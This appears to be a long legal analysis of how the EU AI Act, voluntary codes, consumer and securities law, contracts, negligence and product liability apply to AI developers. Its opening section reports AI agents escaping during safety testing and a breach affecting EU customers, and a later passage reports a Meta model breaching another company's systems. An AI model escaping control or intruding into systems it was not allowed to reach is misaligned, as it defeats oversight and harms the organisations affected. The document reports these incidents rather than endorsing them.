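Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping. He thought it a stretch to count an agent's escape as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces these comments and an anonymous Commission official's reply. The official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face breach had affected customers in the EU.

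Virkkunen has said publicly that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. If the exemption removed all testing from the Act, the word "development" would have little effect. People familiar with the Commission's plans have similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

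Scannell's side can answer that Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole Act, so a later article cannot bring testing back into scope. That answer is stronger for OpenAI's "unreleased" model than for GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol was already on sale, as the contrast between the two implies. The Commission also has to connect the incidents to the EU, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market. That may be why the Commission asked which European organisations the agents had reached.

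OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for something that happened in July. The duties had applied for a year when the agents escaped, but the Commission's power to impose fines did not begin until 2 August. Weaknesses in the companies' safeguards that continued after that date would be easier to penalise.

### What signing has done for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face formal investigations despite signing the Code. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found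 a breach.

Meta is a rough comparison because it refused to sign the code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in early August Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Under the Commission's policy, a non-signatory should have attracted at least as many questions as a signatory, yet the reports of follow-up requests and planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's incident may have been less serious or have had no link to Europe, and the Commission does not publish every request it sends. This one case cannot show that Meta was treated more leniently, but it does not support the idea that signatories are.

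Signing may even make a company easier to investigate. A signatory has given the AI Office an unredacted safety framework, so officials can compare what the company promised to do about loss of control with what it did. Meta did not sign, so officials would have to base a case against it on the single sentence about risk in Article 55.

The Commission has not yet fined any provider of a general-purpose AI model, so it has never had to decide how much weight code commitments deserve when setting a fine under Article 101. If it fines a signatory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, its reasons should give the first indication of whether signing reduces a fine, and by how much. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether signatories receive the lighter treatment they were promised, because most of the AI Office's dealings with companies are confidential.

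### Who checks what signatories report?

The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan put the unit's staff at 36 in July. On either figure, the unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and those people must also evaluate models and prepare any investigation.

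Limited staff will affect which parts of the Code get enforced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reported that the Commission plans to draw on a panel of scientists and a pool of specialist safety firms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against neglecting fundamental rights by spending all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, also saw a political obstacle, because the Trump administration might treat enforcement against American developers as an attack on US commercial interests.

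A small regulator has to take much of what companies report on trust. In November, campaign groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain, and researchers such as Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

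The disinformation code supports their concern, since regulators could not tell from years of self-reporting whether platforms had kept their commitments. The DSA now requires an annual outside audit of code commitments. The AI Act has no equivalent, although the Code asks for external evaluation of some models and the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model directly. The Commission needs staff to organise these examinations and judge the results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit.

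## When can a company be held to its own public promise?

Regulators, customers and investors can hold a company to a public promise if they can show that the company broke it and that the promise mattered to people who bought its products or shares. They do not need a safety statute, because ordinary consumer, securities and contract law applies to what a company says when it sells something, including what it says about a voluntary code. Much therefore depends on how the company worded the promise.

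### EU consumer law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, bans businesses from misleading consumers. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking a commitment in a code of conduct is misleading if:

- the company has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
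- the company indicates in its dealings with consumers, for example in an advertisement, that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

A company that signed the GPAI Code but did not publicize it would not meet the third condition. If a chatbot company advertised that it follows the Code, a consumer authority could act against it for breaking a firm commitment, separately from any action by the AI Office. The Code's call for a "healthy risk culture" would probably not count as a firm commitment. Its deadline of five business days for giving the AI Office a safety framework clearly would, but few people choose a chatbot because of that deadline, so the last condition would be hard to meet.

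It is less clear whether Article 6(2)(b) covers a policy that one company writes for itself. The European Parliament and Council defined a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, for "traders who undertake to be bound by the code". That definition fits an industry code better. For a company's own policy, an authority could instead use the general ban in Article 6(1), which covers false statements about "the extent of the trader's commitments".

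Some claims are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that they affected consumers' decisions. Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive includes falsely claiming to have signed a code and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed one. A developer that had refused to sign the GPAI Code therefore could not advertise itself as a signatory. xAI would be wise to mention that it signed only the safety and security chapter if it advertises its signature.

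Pavillon, a legal researcher at the University of Groningen, studied how the Directive and codes of conduct affect each other in three member states, and thought codes could help advance consumer protection. But the Directive covers only sales to consumers, so a bank that builds its customer service on a developer's model would have to rely on its contract.

### The FTC and the Google case

In the United States, the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. It set out three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement:

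1. There is a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers in question are interpreting it reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, and it presumes that express claims are material. It generally ignores puffery, meaning untestable boasts such as "the best coffee in town". The same rule covers industry codes and a company's own policies, so the FTC avoids the EU's difficulty over what counts as a code.

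The FTC's 2012 case against Google shows how a company can be held to a promise to follow an industry code. It began with Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in 2010. The FTC alleged that Google had broken its privacy promises in how it used Gmail users' information. Google settled in 2011 without paying a fine, but accepted an order not to misrepresent how it protected privacy or how far it complied with any privacy programme.

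Google ran the DoubleClick advertising network, which tracked people across websites with cookies, small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser. People could opt out, but Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to, because Safari blocked these cookies by default. Safari made an exception, however, for sites the user had submitted a form to. Google's code submitted an invisible form, and Safari then accepted the DoubleClick cookies. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, exposed the practice in February 2012.

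The FTC alleged that Google had broken the 2011 order in three ways. Google had told Safari users that it would not place tracking cookies and would not use the information to show them targeted advertisements. It had also said that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association that required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google did not have to join the association, but once it told the public that it followed the code, the FTC could treat a breach as a false statement.

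In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then a record penalty for breaking an FTC order and equal to about five hours of its 2011 revenue. Google denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on the claim about the code. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already bound by the earlier order. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, so it seeks an order and asks for penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC's Safe Harbour cases followed the same pattern, and most ended in orders without fines.

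### Investors and vague statements

Investors can sue a US company over false or misleading statements that affected its share price. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they must show that the statement concerned a material fact, that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused their loss. Courts often dismiss claims about ethics codes because they find that the statements did not concern a material fact.

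Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct, and the share price fell. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational". It sets out how employees should behave and does not guarantee that they will. In 2019 another appeals court dismissed a similar case against the health insurer Cigna, calling its general statements about compliance a textbook example of puffery.

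Measurable claims about safety are riskier for a company than vague assurances. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had published accident rates that made its mines look safer than they were, while assuring the market that safety came first. The assurance alone might have passed as puffery, a claim too vague to sue over, but investors could check it against the numbers. In 2012 a federal court allowed the case to proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

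Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, contains both a general and a specific statement on its cover pages. The first is about its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, which a court would probably consider too general to be false. The second is that a trust of financially disinterested trustees will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of its directors. If that were untrue, investors could prove it from the company's documents. Once a registration statement takes effect, buyers in the public offering can also sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving intent.

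Companies reduce this exposure by warning investors about what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 335-page filing includes 93 pages of risk factors. One risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to implement adequate safety measures. An investor who had that warning would struggle to argue that Anthropic had guaranteed its safeguards would keep up.

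A warning about a risk can mislead if the harm has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue because they alleged that Facebook already knew Cambridge Analytica had misused such data.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even though the purpose sounds like a promise to everybody.

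### Contracts and public purchasing

A public promise can also become part of a contract, though usually only if it is definite. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the seller of an inhaler had advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both. The company argued that the advertisement was a mere boast, but the English Court of Appeal ordered it to pay. In the advertisement, the company had named a sum, set conditions, and stated that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

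After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, passengers sued the airline for breaking the privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the claim in 2004, reasoning that a general statement of company policy is not normally a contract and that the passengers had not alleged that they had read it. EU consumers are in a stronger position because a 2019 directive on digital content and services requires courts to consider a seller's public statements when deciding what quality and security the buyer could reasonably expect.

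Writing the policy into the contract is more reliable, but the company that drafts the contract decides whom the policy binds. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers and their users to comply with its Usage Policy, but that clause does not oblige Anthropic to follow its own safety policy. A customer that wanted such an obligation would have to negotiate for it.

Large buyers have the bargaining power to write voluntary standards into their contracts, and governments are the largest buyers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes recommended security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. Companies with no government business can ignore these requirements, but defence contractors usually have to implement them because of a standard clause in their contracts. A contractor that lies about its compliance can be liable under the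 False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, and employees can bring the case and share the proceeds. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine manufacturer, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in its Pentagon and NASA contracts.

Government buyers can also use this power against a developer's own safety rules. Anthropic refused to allow the US Department of War all lawful uses of its models, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February President Trump announced an order for the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found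 that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by giving up its restrictions, so a company can also lose business by keeping a promise.

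### Three sentences compared

Suppose an AI developer publishes each of these sentences on the page where it sells subscriptions:

| | EU consumer law | FTC | US investors | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Too vague to verify | Probably puffery | Probably puffery | No definite duty |
| "We will test every frontier model before release" | Firm and largely verifiable | Deceptive if the company skips tests and keeps making the claim | Risky if managers know it is untrue | Binding if the contract includes it |
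| "We may adjust our safeguards" | No commitment to break | Risky if it hides a change that matters to users | Misleading if the company has already weakened them | May be an unfair term for EU consumers |

The first sentence carries little risk on its own, but context can change that, as it did for Massey. The risk would be greater if the company published the sentence beside a test result it knew was wrong.

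The second promise, to test every frontier model before release, creates the most legal exposure. If the developer releases an untested model because a rival has launched one, the FTC would have evidence that an express claim was false, and it presumes express claims to be material. An EU authority would also have to show that the average consumer would have decided differently. That is plausible if the skipped tests covered how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, but harder to show if they covered whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. Investors would have to show that managers never meant to keep the promise, or repeated it after they knew that the company had skipped the tests, because a promise about the future is not fraudulent merely because the company later breaks it. The statement "We tested every frontier model before release" would be easier to attack, since it was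 either true or false when the company published it.

Even the second sentence leaves room for argument. The developer could say the product was an update and not a new "frontier model", an hour of automated questions was a "test", or a preview for selected customers was not a "release". It would lose most of these defences if it had promised that an outside evaluator would spend two weeks testing every new model before any customer could use it.

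The third sentence appeals to the company because it commits it to nothing, but it does not cancel a promise elsewhere on the page. A company that advertised a specific safeguard and then removed it could not rely on a vague reservation in small print. Using the word "may" is also risky for the company if the change has already happened, as Facebook found with its warning to investors. EU law restricts consumer contract terms that let a seller change a product without a valid reason stated in the contract.

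### Does liability discourage precise promises?

It probably does, since a lawyer who wanted to minimise risk would choose the first or third sentence over the second. The disinformation code provides some evidence. Several platforms reduced their commitments shortly before these became subject to an outside audit under the Digital Services Act, although some also had other reasons.

Anthropic's safety policy is a more ambiguous example. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, argues that the 2023 version contained one commitment that bound the company, to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and that the company has since replaced it. "Bound" is too strong legally, because Anthropic could always rewrite the policy. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and attributed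 the update to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, so the change does not show that fear of lawsuits made the company vaguer. The change did affect what outsiders could enforce. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section of recommendations for industry-wide safety, which are not promises about Anthropic's own conduct.

Companies have reasons to make precise promises despite the legal risk. A business customer comparing two developers learns nothing from "we take safety seriously", and a company that already tests every model gives up little by saying so. Liability should mainly deter promises that a company doubts it can keep, and the public may be better off without those. It is more worrying if a developer wants to commit to something difficult, such as delaying a profitable model, but stays silent because it might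 fail.

Legislators can reduce this problem by penalising vagueness as well. The EU did so for environmental advertising in a 2024 directive. A company may not claim that it will reach an environmental goal, such as climate neutrality, unless it has made clear and verifiable commitments, published a realistic plan, and arranged for an independent expert to check its progress regularly. The directive does not cover claims about AI safety. Legislators can also require developers to publish a safety policy and penalise them for breaching it, as some recent statutes do.

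### The 2026 inquiries and state lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House the day before. Signing it did not shield their companies from investigation, and any company that advertises its adherence will be making a new claim that the FTC can check.

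On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), the agency requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A spokesperson told CBS News that the purpose was to gather information about potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

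The FTC has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of making a false safety claim. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first news reports did not describe any specific conduct under examination. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials may compare what the companies advertised with what happened in the incidents. They may also be considering the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which covers serious harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. An unfairness case would not require a broken promise, so the companies could not defend themselves by arguing that their promises were vague.

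States have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, also on 14 October, each in a court of their own state. The eight October suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Many such laws, unlike section 5 of the FTC Act, allow penalties for a first violation.

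The complaints combine an argument about the product with one about what OpenAI told customers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the states' case that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. On the second argument, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things.

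"Safe" is harder to judge than "tested". OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person takes it to mean that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer. The states can reply that parents would at least take it to mean that the product does not coach children to hurt themselves. Courts distinguish puffery from claims that can be checked, and OpenAI's public response contains both. It calls its protections for young people "industry-leading", which is close to puffery, and lists parental controls and break reminders, which anyone can check. It also acknowledges that no system can be perfect.

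Consumer protection suits can be expensive even without a final judgment. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But the size of such settlements reflects alleged harm to children as well as false claims, so it is a poor guide to the cost of breaking a promise to test models.

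### When competitors promise the same thing

A promise can also create legal risk if a company makes it together with its rivals. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

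*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the evidence the plaintiffs cite. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down in favour of stronger safety measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. They do not object to a company slowing its own work, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

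The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. US antitrust law lets competitors behave alike if each decides independently, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to bring a case. Public support for an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a joint schedule for releasing models would be. But even if the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, it might be illegal despite its safety purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ethics rule that banned members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too unsafe.

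This gives companies a reason to keep joint promises vague too. A signed commitment by four rivals to delay their next models by six months would be strong evidence of an agreement, while a shared statement that safety matters would be very little evidence of one.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies do not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

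Official guidance would be a more modest alternative to an exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they could publish a similar statement about AI incidents and dangerous capabilities. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Neither option binds private plaintiffs, so guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, although a judge might find it persuasive.

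Only Congress can remove the private risk, and it has already reduced it for some joint work. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Developers might be able to use this law for joint research on safety tests. An agreement to release models more slowly would be much harder to fit under it, because such an agreement directly limits what customers can buy.

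## Does following a code protect a company that is sued for harm?

Following a code helps a company defend itself against an injury claim, but it rarely decides the case. In a negligence claim, a court can accept that following the code is evidence of reasonable care and still find the company negligent. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a company may be liable even if it was careful, so evidence of care matters less. A few US states give companies that follow a recognised framework a stronger defence, but only against narrow kinds of claim.

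### Industry practice in a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A Wisconsin jury instruction reproduced in CALI's *Negligence* defines ordinary care as the care that a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances. A code is useful evidence of what that care requires because experts wrote it before the accident, so hindsight did not influence it. However, the code may itself fall short of reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless in the same way.

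The leading American case on whether following industry custom protects a company is still the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received radio warnings of the storm and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs, so the owner could argue that it had not broken any general custom.

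The tug owner still lost the case. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Hand thought common practice was usually reasonable, but that courts decide what care the law requires. The court technically found the tugs unseaworthy rather than the owner negligent, but American courts have applied the reasoning to negligence ever since.

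The modern rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts is that compliance with custom is evidence that conduct was not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence" (quoted in OpenCasebook). The Restatement is a summary of US law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, and courts often follow it. Conversely, departing from custom is evidence of negligence, but a jury may decide that the company's own method was just as safe.

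The weight courts give a voluntary code depends on who wrote it and how closely it addresses the danger. Breaking a statute is more serious than departing from a code. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a company is negligent if, without excuse, it violates a statute designed to prevent the type of accident its conduct caused and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The injured person then doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done.

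Medicine used to be the main exception, because American courts generally let doctors' customary practice set the standard of care. But according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" standard in 2024, under which customary practice is relevant but not decisive.

### British codes of practice

English courts follow a similar approach, and complying with a code can help a defendant. In 1972 the British government published a code that recommended a limit of 90 decibels for people who worked all day in steady noise. Workers in knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire later sued over hearing loss from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the Supreme Court held by three to two that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s.

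In *Baker*, two larger employers could not rely on the code for as long as the other employers, because they had known more about the risk. The developer of an advanced AI model usually knows more about its dangers than the people who write a safety code, so a court that followed *Baker* might give the developer less credit for doing only what the code recommends.

Codes approved under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 have a stronger effect, but only in criminal cases. For example, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, has approved a code on legionella, a bacterium that grows in water systems and can cause fatal pneumonia. Under section 17, departing from an approved code is not itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that a hotel skipped a relevant precaution in the code, the court must treat that part of the case as proved unless the hotel shows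 that it met the legal requirement another way.

The burden therefore moves to the defendant only after the prosecution proves a departure from the code. A hotel that followed the code has a good answer to the charge, and the regulator tells employers that following it is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. However, Section 17 does not make that answer conclusive, whereas the Online Safety Act does for services that take Ofcom's recommended measures.

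A hotel worker who caught the disease and sued for damages could not use section 17 to shift the burden of proof. The worker could offer the code as evidence but would still have to prove negligence. Since 2013, breach of most British health and safety regulations has not by itself given an injured worker a claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed it to close a one-day gap between the old and new rules. "Product" now includes software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops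 or supplies it commercially.

Under the Directive, individuals but not companies can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, although a victim may have a claim under other laws.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Safety rules and codes could affect such a claim at three points:

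1. **Deciding whether the product was defective.** Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including relevant safety requirements, how the company presented the product and whether it can keep learning after sale.
2. **Presuming a defect.** Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
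3. **Excusing the manufacturer.** Under Article 11, a company is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to complying with legal requirements. In its preamble to the Directive, the European Union explains that compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect.

The defence of complying with legal requirements is very narrow. Suppose a law required every delivery robot to stop immediately if it lost its internet connection, and one stopped in front of a cyclist. The manufacturer could argue that the law required the dangerous design. A manufacturer that met every legal requirement but overlooked a different danger could not use this defence.

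### Why a voluntary code does not fit

A voluntary code does not count as something the law requires under Article 7. A court can still consider it among the circumstances, and a code that most of an industry follows may influence how much safety the public can expect. But the Directive gives that evidence no fixed weight, and the court assesses how safe the product was rather than how much effort the company made.

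Breaking a code does not trigger the presumption in Article 10 either, because the code is not mandatory. The facts behind the breach might trigger it if they also show that the company broke a binding rule. For example, a developer that skips the risk assessment in the GPAI Code may also have breached Article 55 of the AI Act. The claimant would then have to persuade the court that Article 55 is a product safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, which is open to dispute because the duty is so general.

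The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems fit Article 10 more easily. The preamble's example is a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its own operation, and the AI Act will require such logging for high-risk systems. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for now claimants have fewer mandatory AI requirements to rely on.

A company that followed a voluntary code cannot use the defence of compliance with legal requirements, because it was free to choose a safer design. A company that followed a harmonised standard probably cannot use it either. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with product safety law, but that presumption does not extend to claims under the Directive. In *James Elliott*, the court similarly distinguished market access from a buyer's contract claim.

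Following a code is also weak support for the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company or the code's drafters knew. If researchers had already published a way to make a chatbot encourage self-harm, its developer could not rely on a code that did not mention it.

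Codes may matter most as a source of evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. A developer that follows the GPAI Code will have risk assessments and test results to hand over. These could show that the developer took care, which helps little under a no-fault rule, or that it knew about the defect.

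### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

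Germany has since joined the countries that are ready to apply the Directive. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply from 1 January 2027, according to the parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK need not.

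A government's delay in transposing the Directive matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an old statute may leave little room for that. The victim might instead have to sue the government for the delay.

Some differences will remain after every country has implemented the Directive. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development risk defence, which the Directive allows. Finnish and Swedish drafts also seemed to make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption in technically complex cases. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive permits this and thinks courts may have to decide.

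### Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Some US states have tried to encourage good practice by offering companies a legal defence. Ohio adopted one for data breaches in 2018. To qualify, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme must suit the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. If the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

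A company that proves all this has a complete defence to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that poor security caused a data breach. The law provides no defence against a customer who sues for breach of contract. Because the company bears the burden of proof, the defence helps only those willing to disclose their security records to the other side.

No company seems to have won on the Ohio defence in a published decision. Many data breach cases settle or fail for other reasons before a court examines the defendant's security, so the lack of a win does not prove the law useless. Companies may also have improved their security because of the law without ever going to court. But after eight years, legislators have little evidence that the promise of a defence changed anything. Utah and Iowa have nevertheless passed similar laws, and Connecticut has a weaker version that protects companies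 only from punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans companies from developing or deploying AI with the aim of, for example, encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Following the guidance is not enough by itself. A company can also avoid liability without following any framework if it discovers the violation through user feedback or adversarial testing.

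The Texas law gives a defence to a developer that "substantially complies" with NIST's guidance, but this standard will be hard to apply. The guidance describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions to choose from, without defining what counts as compliance. The uncertainty matters less because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The defence does not protect a developer from a negligence claim by an injured person.

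Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Companies that met its detailed requirements would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Those that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if they also followed NIST's AI framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one that applies from January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. It does not include the general duty of care or the framework defence.

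| Law | What the company must prove | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and compliance with it | Complete defence to tort claims over data breaches |
| Texas, in force 2026 | It discovered the violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework | No liability under the Texas AI law; no effect on private injury claims |
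| Colorado, from 2027 | No framework defence available | None |

### The same fire, three developers

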